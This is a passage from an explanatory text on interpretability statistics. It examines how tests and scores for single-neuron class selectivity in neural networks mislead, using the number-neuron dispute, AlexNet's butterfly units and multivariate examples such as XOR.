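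Zeros can also hide a difference between classes. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. If a neuron's totals before ReLU are around −1 for dogs and −5 for ships, its output is zero for both. Hod and colleagues measured correlations between neurons using the totals from before ReLU, because they expected the size of a negative total to carry information about missing features. But the next layer receives only the zeros, so a class difference that exists only below zero can't affect the network's answer through that neuron.

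### Differences that come from something other than class

Photographs of ships and aeroplanes contain a lot of sea and sky, so they tend to be bluer than photographs of cats. A neuron that responds to blue will have unequal class means, and an ANOVA on class alone can't distinguish selectivity for class from selectivity for blue. A researcher can include each photograph's blueness in the analysis, or choose photographs so that the classes are equally blue. Both methods control only for properties the researcher thought of.

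Matching one property can also create a difference in another. For example, changing the number of dots in a picture always changes something else. If the dots stay the same size, more dots cover more area. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, made one set of pictures in which the dots always covered 1,200 pixels in total. This kept the area constant but made dot size vary with number, so a single dot covered 1,200 pixels, while each of 30 dots covered 40. In another set, the outline around the dots stayed the same for all pictures with more than four dots. No single set is free of confounds, so they looked for units that responded to number in the same way across all three of their sets.

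### Choosing neurons and measuring them on the same data

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons whose activations are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher shows the network 20 photographs of cats and 20 of dogs, ranks the neurons by how much higher their average activation is for cats than for dogs, and keeps the top ten. The average gap for those ten will be about one standard deviation, which most researchers would call a large effect. On 40 new photographs, the same ten neurons will have an average gap of about zero.

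This mistake is known as circular analysis or double dipping. Correcting the p-values would keep most of the noise neurons off the list, but the effect sizes of the listed neurons that do differ would still be too large on average, because a neuron is more likely to make the list if chance has exaggerated its difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2009 work by Vul and colleagues on similar analyses in neuroscience, which produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The remedy is to choose neurons on one half of the inputs and measure them on the other.

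Graphs can be circular too. Nasr and colleagues took each unit's preferred number to be the one with its highest average response, then averaged the response curves of all units that shared a preference. Because both steps used the same pictures, the averaged curves would have peaked at the preferred number even if the units had produced only noise. But noise would have left the curves flat everywhere else, and the published curves fall gradually on both sides of the peak. The units were therefore responding to something that changes smoothly with the number of dots, though the curves alone can't show that it was number.

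### The dispute over number neurons

Nasr and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, not to count. When they showed it their 336 dot pictures, seven for each combination of number and picture set, 3,601 units (9.6%) passed their two-part rule: a significant effect of number, and no significant effect of picture set or of the interaction. These units' response curves closely resembled those of neurons in monkeys. A small second network, trained only on the activity of these units, was 81% accurate at classifying whether two new pictures had the same number of dots, where guessing would give 50%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a sense of number can emerge as a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

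In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu repeated the test with more pictures. With 20 per combination, only about 2% of the units passed, and with 80, none did. They also ran the original test on the same network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed. They concluded that the original finding resulted from using too few pictures for so many units.

False positives don't explain the falling numbers. An ANOVA tests each unit separately, so having more units increases the number of false positives but not their rate, and chance would explain only about 376 of the 3,601 passes. If the units' responses had not depended on the pictures, about 1% would have kept passing however many pictures Zhang and Wu used. The count fell to zero, which is below chance, so the units must have been responding to something that disqualified them.

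The likely cause is the second half of the rule. Suppose number explains 20% of a unit's variance, the picture set explains 1%, and there is no interaction. As the sample grows, both effects become easier to detect:

| Pictures per combination | F for number | F for picture set | p for picture set | Counts as number-selective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 20 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 0.003 | No |
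| 80 | 64 | 24 | below 0.000000001 | No |

The unit behaves identically in all three rows, and number always matters 20 times as much as the picture set.

Nasr and colleagues treated a non-significant effect of picture set as evidence that a unit responded to number in the abstract, but seven pictures per combination were too few to show that. The units that Zhang and Wu eliminated, however, may still have responded strongly to number. An effect size for each factor would have helped to settle the question. A better rule would set a limit in advance, for example that picture set may explain at most 1% of the variance, and require the data to show that the true value is below it. More pictures would then help a unit qualify if its true value is below the limit.

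A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* asked for eta squared for this reason. The reviewer also noted that a network might perceive number without number-selective units, and that the paper reported no correction for multiple tests. The reviewer estimated that about 1% of the identified units were false positives, which is too low. The threshold passes 1% of the unresponsive units tested, so up to 376 of the original 3,601 identified units, or about 10%, could be false positives. This count also treats the units as separate, but they come from 768 feature maps with 49 positions each, and units in the same map share weights. The 3,601 units could come from as few as 74 maps.

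Units can pass the rule even with a large sample. When Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to report the number of dots, 68.4% of its units passed at first, and about 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination. But these pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures. When they made the dots vary 50% more in size, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. Its units had passed a test of independence from three particular sets of pictures, which is weaker than responding to number whatever the dots look like.

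Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), replaced the dots with everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts, and used 16,000 test images. Only 0.39% of units passed in a network trained on objects, and 0.05% in one trained on number. Both are below the 1% that unresponsive units would produce, so here too the rule was probably rejecting units that responded to the type of image. Despite having so few passing units, the number-trained network was far better than chance at telling 16 numbers apart, so the share of units that pass is a poor guide to whether a network can judge number.

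The result from the untrained network is a more serious problem for the original claim, since it used the same pictures and the same rule. Nasr and Nieder themselves later found the same pattern in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, where 16.9% of units passed before training and 10.5% after training on objects. They used 600 pictures with zero to four dots, about 40 per combination if they divided them equally. Zhang and Wu's results suggest that few units would pass at that sample size, but 10.5% did. The two tests are hard to compare, because this one used a much narrower range of numbers and included zero, shown as an empty picture.

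Nasr and Nieder also found that training changed the units in ways that counting the selective ones would not reveal. In the untrained network, more of the selective units preferred one end of the range, so their responses mostly rose or fell with number instead of peaking in the middle. The average responses were also less consistent, with a standard error of 0.35 compared with 0.043 after training. Their claim that training shapes number responses is therefore better supported than the claim that training creates them.

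Other researchers treated the untrained result as a discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet and still found number tuning. They proposed that this could explain how newborn animals have a sense of number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* describes a possible mechanism, in which repeated convolution and pooling even out properties such as size. Researchers have also found face-selective units in untrained networks, according to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*.

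The result from the untrained network is strong evidence against the claim that learning to recognise objects produces number-selective units, but it supports the claim that the network's layout is enough to produce them. In either case, the units might be responding to some other property of dot pictures that varies with number. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) tested this with realistic scenes in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*. According to Brandes and colleagues' summary, number could not be read above chance from units chosen with dot pictures when the images were realistic, and in a network trained on objects, leaving those units out improved the reading of number from the rest. This is the best evidence in the dispute that the units are not general number detectors, and it doesn't depend on how many of them pass a significance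 test.

### Shuffled labels and random weights

The untrained network in this dispute served as a null model, a system known to lack the claimed property. Researchers run the same analysis on a null model to see how much of the result remains. The two most common kinds use shuffled labels or random weights, and they rule out different explanations for a result.

To shuffle the labels, a researcher keeps every activation but reassigns the class labels at random, so that a photograph of a cat might now count as a ship. Any link between activation and class is then accidental. The researcher recalculates F, repeats this $B$ times, and counts how many shuffles give an F at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

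$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } F \geq F_{\text{real}}}{B + 1}$$

The p-value can never be zero because one is added to both its numerator and its denominator. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

Shuffling the labels doesn't assume a bell curve, so it gives the right answer for the mostly silent "frog" neuron. It can also correct for testing many neurons at once if the researcher records the highest F in the layer for each shuffle and compares every neuron with those maxima. When tokens come from the same article, their labels have to be moved together as a block. But shuffling also breaks the link between class and colour, so a neuron that responds only to blue will easily produce a significant result.

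A random-weight control runs the same test, with the same photographs and labels, on an untrained network. The ships in the photographs are still bluer than the cats, and some random neurons will respond to blue, so they can appear selective for ships. If as many neurons pass the test in the random network as in the trained one, the photographs and the network's architecture are enough to explain the count.

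Sederberg and Nemenman (2019), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, show how much the two null models can differ. In earlier recordings from mice, some brain cells that excite their neighbours and some that inhibit them were selective for a choice between slow and fast trains of pulses. One explanation was that the brain wires these cells together in specific patterns. Sederberg and Nemenman instead simulated 14 circuits with random connections and fed them pulses at 8 or 16 per second. They adjusted pulse strength to keep average activity the same at both rates, so that cells would not be selective simply because fast trains excited the whole circuit more.

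The researchers scored each cell by the probability that it was more active on a fast trial than on a slow one, and compared the score with those from shuffled labels. About 5% of cells should have passed by chance, but between 14% and 82% did, depending on the circuit, with an average of about 36%. The selectivity was real, since a simple classifier could use the cells' activity to tell slow from fast with 69% to 86% accuracy. But it was weak, as the scores differed from 0.5 by only 0.04 on average. Which cells were selective also depended on the rates. When these changed to 10 and 20 per second, an average of 22% of cells gained or lost their selectivity.

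A comparison with shuffled labels would have correctly supported the claim that these cells are choice-selective, but only the random circuit shows that such selectivity needs no special wiring. The wide range also makes a single random network an unreliable baseline. The gap between 12.8% and 9.6% in the number dispute may be weak evidence about the effect of training if another set of random weights could have given a very different figure.

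*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses this by comparing the trained model with 100 random networks in each test. It tests probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a whole layer, but the method would work equally well for single neurons. In the first experiment, probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was positive. At every layer of the trained model they beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks.

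The information can still be present when a trained network does no better than the random ones. You can tell a lot about a review from words like "terrible", and random layers pass on much of what is in the words. The comparison measures what the trained layers add. To isolate that, a third experiment kept a small language model's trained word representations and randomised only the layers after them. It then used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer and 38% after the last random one. They did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what the word representations held.

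*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* compared single neurons in two trained language models with neurons in networks with random weights. It scored how well each neuron could separate pairs of categories, such as two meanings of one word or true and false statements about a relation, and took the best neuron in every layer for each of 576 such tasks. Picking the best of thousands of neurons exaggerates the score, but the random networks went through the same selection, so the comparison should cancel much of the exaggeration. The trained neurons still scored much higher.

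The paper then compared the top 1% of neurons for different tasks. In the random networks, the lists for any two tasks shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In the trained models the overlap was larger, especially between tasks of the same type. Unlike the counts of number units, this comparison is evidence that training produced the selectivity. It doesn't show that each neuron serves one function, since some neurons performed well on both factual and other tasks.

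Neither kind of null model tests whether single neurons are special. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists one better suited to that question, a random rotation of a layer's activity. A rotation replaces the layer's neurons with the same number of random mixtures of them and loses no information. If 30% of the neurons and 30% of the mixtures pass a selectivity test, the layer carries information about class, but the test gives no reason to look for it in individual neurons.

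## Is a neuron with a large class difference a detector of that class?

A neuron may be a poor detector of a class even if the difference between its class means survives correction for multiple tests, holds up on new photographs and does not appear in networks with random weights. A detector has to respond to most members of the class, and most of the inputs it responds to have to be members. Researchers have devised many selectivity scores, but several measure only one of these conditions, or neither.

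### What the common measures reward

The class selectivity index compares means. If $\mu_A$ is the mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is the mean for all other inputs,

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

The index is 0 if the means are equal and 1 if the neuron is silent for everything outside the class.

To calculate precision among the top 60 inputs, a researcher takes the 60 inputs that activate the neuron most and finds the share that come from the most common class. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if this share was above 0.75. The measure excludes every member of the class outside the top 60.

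Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also use the inputs that activate a neuron most, but count the smallest number of classes needed to account for a fixed share of those inputs' total activation. With 100 images, a neuron scores 1 if one class is enough and still scores 0.96 if it takes five. They too call their measure a class selectivity index, so the name may refer to different measures in different papers.

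Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation $a$ reduces uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the class ($c$ = yes or no):

$$I = \sum_{a,c} p(a,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, so a neuron that becomes less active for cats can score as high as one that fires for them. *INTENSE* (2026), a mutual-information method for brain recordings, therefore adds a filter to exclude cells that become less active.

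The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random member of the class activates the neuron more than a random non-member. It equals the Mann-Whitney count divided by the number of member/non-member pairs. A neuron that ranks members above non-members no more often than chance scores 0.5, and one that ranks every member above every non-member scores 1.

Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class that activates the neuron more than any non-member does. It is strict, since a single mislabelled photograph can reduce a good neuron's score to zero.

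Informedness is the hit rate (the share of members above a threshold) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of non-members above it). Researchers usually report its value at the best threshold.

The last measure is the entropy of activation rates. For each class, the researcher finds the share of inputs that give an activation above zero, then divides these rates by their sum to get $\tilde{p}_c$:

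$$H = -\sum_c \tilde{p}_c \log_2 \tilde{p}_c$$

A low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in few classes. Dividing by the sum removes information about how often the neuron fires. A neuron that fires only for cats has an entropy of zero whether it fires for 1% of them or all of them.

These measures can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. An example is three neurons from the small classifier, tested on 1,000 photographs of cats and 9,000 others. Neuron 17, the horizontal-edge neuron, has a mean output of 5.3 for cats and 5.0 for the rest. Neuron 40 outputs 100 for one in ten cat photographs and one in 200 photographs in each other class. Neuron 62 outputs 10 for nine in ten cat photographs and one in ten of the others. Neurons 40 and 62 output 0 for all remaining photographs.

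| Measure | Neuron 17 | Neuron 40 | Neuron 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Precision in top 60 (ties broken at random) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information, in bits (maximum 0.47) | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informedness | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, in bits (maximum 3.32; lower is more selective) | 3.32 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

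Neuron 40 misses 900 of the 1,000 cats, while neuron 62 misses 100. Yet neuron 40 scores better on the index, precision and entropy, and recall at perfect precision does not distinguish between any of the three neurons.

Some researchers score neurons on several measures. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering emotion in a vision-language model, uses four: the standardised difference in means, the distance of the class mean from the overall mean, how often a neuron is in the top 1% of its layer, and entropy. It computes entropy from the whole distribution of activations, so the measure reflects how strongly a neuron responds, which entropy based on rates does not.

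### How the class selectivity index misleads

Neuron 40 has a high index because of a few very strong responses. It does not respond to nine cats in ten, but its mean response is still 10 for cats, compared with 0.5 for everything else. The index is therefore 9.5/10.5, or 0.90.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs…*, constructed more extreme cases with ten classes of 100 images. A unit that responds to only one of the 1,000 images has an index of 1, the same as a unit that responds strongly to all 100 images of one class and to nothing else. The index can also be far too low. A unit that is highly active for every image, but always slightly more active for one class, separates that class perfectly and has an index of only 0.06.

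A neuron that rarely responds can have a high index even if its responses have nothing to do with class. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes with 700 photographs each, and a neuron fires with equal strength for one in every 1,000 photographs, chosen at random. The average class contains 0.7 of these photographs, but the class with the most will almost certainly contain at least four. The index for that class is at least (4 − 0.7)/(4 + 0.7), or 0.70.

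The index also assumes that activations are never negative. Subtracting 5 from every activation of neuron 17 raises its index from 0.03 to 1, and subtracting 5.1 raises it to 3. The t-test, ANOVA and AUROC don't change, and the next layer could undo the subtraction by adding a constant. Many neurons in language models can produce negative values, so the index is unreliable for them. *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) uses an index of the same form to compare responses to two orientations. Its simulated responses run from −1 to 1, so it first rescales them to run from 0 to 1. This keeps the index within bounds but makes it depend on how the responses were rescaled.

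### Rare classes

When a class is rare, a neuron with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate can still fire almost entirely for non-members. Suppose a neuron fires for 90% of the members of a class and 10% of non-members, and the class is one of 1,000 equally common ones. Among a million inputs, the neuron fires for 900 of the 1,000 members and 99,900 of the 999,000 non-members, so only 0.9% of its firings are for members of the class.

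When the same neuron fires, it would be right 50% of the time with ten equally common classes and 90% of the time with two. To be right half the time with 1,000 classes, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. With its actual rates, its informedness is 0.8 however many classes there are, because hit rates and false-alarm rates don't depend on how common the class is. AUROC doesn't either. Informedness and AUROC measure how well the neuron separates members of the class from non-members, but interpreting a particular firing also requires the base rate, the share of inputs that belong to the class.

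### The butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues compared several of these measures on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million training photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Using training photographs and keeping only the correctly classified ones probably both made the units look more selective than they are.

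Of the 2,239 units sampled in the last hidden layer, fc7, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 photographs. The unit with the highest index in any hidden layer, 0.94, had only 11 photographs from one class among its top 100.

A high index often did not single out one class. In fc7 the average index was 0.85 for a unit's best class and 0.83 for its second best. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest responses was orangutans, at 14%. People saw dogs in pictures the team generated to excite a unit in an earlier layer. The photograph that excited this unit most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean response was "monitor".

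The team's best-known example is fc6.1199, a unit in the layer before fc7. Its index is 0.92, and 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show Monarch butterflies, so by Zhou's criterion it is a Monarch detector. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of them. The rest are spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 produce no activation. A lower threshold includes more Monarchs, but also far more photographs of other things.

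No unit had a recall at perfect precision above 0.08. The highest-scoring unit was another Monarch unit, and at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

Gale and colleagues also report that the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, had a "false alarm rate" above 99%. They use the term for the share of the unit's firings that are wrong, but it normally means the share of non-members of the class that make a unit fire. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of non-members made this unit fire. With 1,241 Monarchs in the set, it also means that at most about 98% of the firings were wrong, so the published figure seems slightly too high.

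This unit is good by the usual standards of signal detection, firing for at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of everything else. But most of its firings are wrong, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. If there were ten equally common classes and the two rates stayed the same, at least 55% of its firings would be correct.

Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of definition. They consider it reasonable to require that, at some threshold, a unit have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. No unit they describe in AlexNet seems to come close to this, because each class is so rare that false alarms far outnumber hits. The standard may be too demanding for a hidden unit, however, since the next layer can combine evidence from thousands of units.

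Some other networks do contain units that detect a class perfectly. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Some hidden units in these networks responded more to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. The networks developed these units when trained to recall a series of words, but not when trained on one word at a time.

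The team also checked more recent image classifiers, using units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors with Network Dissection. This method compares the parts of a picture that activate a unit with the parts that people have marked as showing a concept. The top-scoring bus unit in one version of GoogLeNet had a mean activation of 72 for buses and 23 for other photographs, but none of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed a bus. For a bus unit in VGG-16, 53 of the top 100 were buses, which is far above chance because only 300 of the 100,000 test photographs showed buses. That unit was active for 99% of buses, but also for 49% of other photographs. Both units respond more to buses on average, but activity in either one is weak evidence that a photograph shows a bus.

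### A good detector of something else

A unit that detects a class poorly may detect another feature well. Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in photographs of Monarchs than in others. If that feature were an orange-and-black pattern, the unit could detect it perfectly and still respond to tigers and miss Monarchs with closed wings. Its low scores would then show that it is a poor Monarch detector, but not that it detects nothing. To test this explanation, researchers would have to label the photographs for the pattern and calculate the same measures for it. Without such a test, anyone could defend any unit by saying that it detects an unnamed feature.

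Some measures are unsuited to such a test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 measures of how well a label describes a neuron. They started with labels that fitted a neuron and altered them in two tests. In the first, they removed half of the positive labels at random, making the description too narrow. In the second, they added random false positives until the number of positive labels had doubled, making it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests.

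The difference in means often failed the first test when the class was rare. Suppose a neuron fires for every butterfly and nothing else, one photograph in 1,000 shows a butterfly, and half of those butterflies are Monarchs. The neuron's mean activation is as high for Monarchs as for butterflies in general. Its mean for all photographs without Monarchs is barely above zero, because only about one in 2,000 of them shows a butterfly. The difference in means is therefore almost as large for the label "Monarch" as for the correct label, "butterfly". The class selectivity index and AUROC are also almost as high for "Monarch".

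Only five measures passed both tests, including the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation and the label. AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is informedness on a different scale, both failed. Oikarinen and colleagues then tried the measures on neurons whose function is known, such as those in an output layer, and correlation best distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones. The square of this correlation is the eta squared for the class against all other inputs, so a researcher who reports eta squared is already using one of the better measures. For the neuron with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate for one of 1,000 classes, the correlation is only about 0.08.

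The meanings of precision and recall depend on which variable is treated as the predictor. If the neuron predicts the class, its precision is the share of its firings that occur on inputs from that class. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as predicting the neuron, so they call this same share recall.

Recent work on tabular models shows that selectivity scores also depend on which labels the researcher includes. Knauer and Rodner, in their search for grandmother cells in TabPFN, ranked neurons by mutual information and found significant results in two of four prediction tasks. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, revised the method and applied it to a newer version of the model. They call a neuron's normalised mutual information with a diagnosis its saliency. Selectivity is the share that this diagnosis contributes to the neuron's total saliency:

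$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{I_{ij}}{\sum_{c} I_{ic}}$$

Here $i$ is the neuron, $j$ is the diagnosis, and the sum is over all diagnoses on the list. A neuron that is equally informative about all of them scores 0.042 on a list of 24 broad diagnoses and 0.003 on a list of 354 narrow ones. A neuron that carries almost no information can still have high selectivity if that information is about one diagnosis. Knauer and colleagues therefore required both information and selectivity to be significant in a test with shuffled labels, which fewer than 1% of neurons passed.

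One of these neurons was selective for diseases of the circulatory system. Among patients with such a disease, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure were two of the four TabPFN input features that shared the most information with the neuron's activation. The neuron may therefore be combining a few entries in the patient's record rather than detecting circulatory disease in general.

A similar problem arises with audio models. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied a model that had learned from audio without class labels. Across eight collections of recordings, they selected the neurons in the lowest 1% or 2% for entropy across classes, then kept those with the highest activation rates for a class. This left an average of 102 neurons per class, compared with 55 in a model of the same design trained with labels. Because cut-offs of this kind always produce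 a list of neurons, the comparison between the two models is more informative than either list. In a collection of speech grouped by gender and nationality, the model trained without labels had class-specific neurons for every class, while the other model had them for only 49%.

Kawamura and colleagues then compared the lists across collections. If a neuron detects coughing, it should be on the list for coughs in both collections that include them. But the "cough" neurons from one collection overlapped more with the "dog" neurons from the other than with its "coughing" neurons, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks. "Train" neurons overlapped with "wind" neurons, probably because many train recordings contain wind. Neurons associated with female or male voices matched much better across collections. Comparing collections is a good check on a label because a feature that accompanies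 the class in one collection may not accompany it in another.

### Several classes in one neuron

All the threshold-based measures assume that a detector responds more strongly to its class than to anything else. A neuron's high activations could instead indicate one class and its moderate activations another. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes such a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50. Its highest activations come from pictures of snow and skiing, and its lower ones from dogs and similar animals. Precision among the top 60 images would make it look like a snow neuron.

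Those lower activations affect the network's predictions. Oikarinen and Weng set each of ResNet-50's neurons to zero in turn and measured how the network's predictions changed for every image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. In AlexNet, the top 60 photographs were less than 0.01% of the set, so precision among them describes a very small part of what a unit does.

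Researchers who start from the strongest responses also find several meanings in one neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe the text that most activates a neuron and sort the descriptions into groups. They found an average of four to six groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and two to three in two smaller models. These counts depend on how finely the language models divide the descriptions. The counts also leave out weaker activations, so they may miss meanings like dogs in the ResNet-50 example.

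Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose assigning each class a range of a neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron. They found that a neuron's activations for any one class roughly follow a bell curve. The range for a class runs from 2.5 standard deviations below the class's mean activation to 2.5 above, which covers nearly 99% of its members. This can work well if the curves for different classes are far apart, but it fails for neuron 17, whose range for cats, 2.8 to 7.8, also contains about 98% of the other photographs.

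The overlap between classes depends on the model in Haider and colleagues' AUROC results, although their paper describes it as minimal. In BERT, on a data set with 14 topics, the overlap between two classes was below 25% in 86% of comparisons. In Llama 3.2 3B, on a data set of emotions, it was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons and above 75% in 42%. Haider and colleagues had trained BERT, but not Llama, further on these classification tasks, and they mainly studied the second-to-last layer. The clear separation in BERT may therefore result partly from training a late layer to distinguish those classes.

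The team also tested the ranges by setting neurons to zero. For Llama on news articles, zeroing 30% of neurons lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points on the target topic and 66 on the other topics. Zeroing them only when their activations fell within the target topic's range lowered accuracy by the same amount on the target topic and by 48 points on the others. The loss on the other topics would probably have shrunk in any case, because the second method changes fewer activations. The remaining 48-point loss is what one would expect if many of the activations for other topics also fall within the target's range.

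## What does testing neurons one at a time miss?

Every test and score described so far uses only one column of the activation table, but the next layer of the network receives all the columns at once. Two classes can have identical distributions on every neuron and still never produce the same combination of activations. A researcher who examines the columns separately may conclude that a layer carries no information about a class when the combination of its activations determines the class exactly.

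The four invented cases below each have two equally common classes, so guessing is right half the time.

### Two neurons whose product is the class

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each output +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The class is A when the two outputs match and B when they differ, so their product is +1 for A and −1 for B.

In both classes, neurons 1 and 2 each output +1 half the time and −1 half the time. All the class means are zero, so a t-test on either neuron can't distinguish the classes. No other test of a single neuron would help, because each neuron's activations have the same distribution in both classes. Each neuron has an AUROC of 0.5 and zero mutual information with the class. But the two activations together determine the class with certainty, because they match in one class and differ in the other.

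This example comes from the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"). *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses a version with a cloud of points at each corner of a square, where opposite corners have the same class.

A linear probe also fails here. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression, a common way to fit such a probe, sets the weights to zero in this case, so the probe does no better than guessing. The best straight line cuts off one corner of the square and classifies three of the four combinations correctly.

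The network needs only one more layer to separate the classes. If two neurons in that layer compute ReLU($x_1 + x_2$) and ReLU($-x_1 - x_2$), their sum is 2 for class A and 0 for class B. Each neuron averages 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so a t-test would easily detect their selectivity but find none in the previous layer.

A researcher can look for such pairs by adding the product of every two neurons' activations as an extra column. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend products of variables when interdependence seems likely and computing resources allow. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and if the class depends on the product of three neurons, every pair would look useless. Exact cases are probably rare in trained networks, since almost any imbalance among the four combinations would make the neurons' means differ slightly between classes.

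### A neuron that helps without differing between classes

In the second case, both neurons' activations have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with each other within each class. Neuron 1's mean activation differs by 0.5 between the classes, while neuron 2's is the same in both.

The "noise" here is variation among photographs of one class. For example, both neurons might respond strongly to brightness, and neuron 1 might also respond a little to fur.

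Neuron 2 fails every univariate test, but its activation gives a good estimate of a photograph's brightness. Subtracting 0.95 times its activation from neuron 1's removes most of the variation due to brightness. The class means stay 0.5 apart, but the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The standard deviation is then 0.31, so the classes are 0.5/0.31, or 1.6, standard deviations apart.

The general formula for this separation is the Mahalanobis distance, $D$:

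$$D^2 = \boldsymbol{\delta}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ lists the difference in means for each neuron. $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For a single neuron, $D$ is just the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. For the pair,

$$D^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 2.56$$

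and $D$ is 1.6, as before.

If the activations follow bell curves with the same covariance in both classes, the best classifier puts its threshold halfway between the class means, $D/2$ from each. Its accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The accuracy is $\Phi(0.25)$, or 60%, with neuron 1 alone and $\Phi(0.80)$, or 79%, with both neurons.

Guyon and Elisseeff use a similar example to warn against dropping the variables that score worst individually before fitting a model to the rest, which is tempting when there are many variables and few inputs. Doing so here would remove neuron 2, and the pair would lose most of its accuracy.

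Two neurons that each pass a test can also be barely more informative together than one is alone. Suppose neuron 2's class means also differed by 0.5, in the same direction as neuron 1's. The pair's $D$ would be 0.51 and its accuracy still 60%, because neuron 2 would mostly repeat neuron 1. If neuron 2's means differed by 0.5 in the opposite direction, $D$ would be 3.16 and accuracy 94%. Neuron 2 would have the same p-value and effect size in both cases.

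### A thousand weak neurons

In the third case, 1,000 neurons are independent of each other within each class, and each neuron's mean activation differs between the two classes by 0.1 standard deviations. Any one of them alone gives an accuracy of 52%.

With 100 photographs per class, a neuron like this has about an 11% chance of reaching p < 0.05. About 109 of the 1,000 will pass, compared with 50 if none differed between classes, and about four of the 109 will appear to prefer the wrong class. After a Bonferroni correction, the expected number that pass falls to 0.4. A careful researcher would probably report that the layer has no class-selective neurons.

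For independent neurons, the Mahalanobis formula simply adds up the squared differences:

$$D^2 = 1{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$$

So $D$ is 3.16, and the ideal joint readout is 94% accurate.

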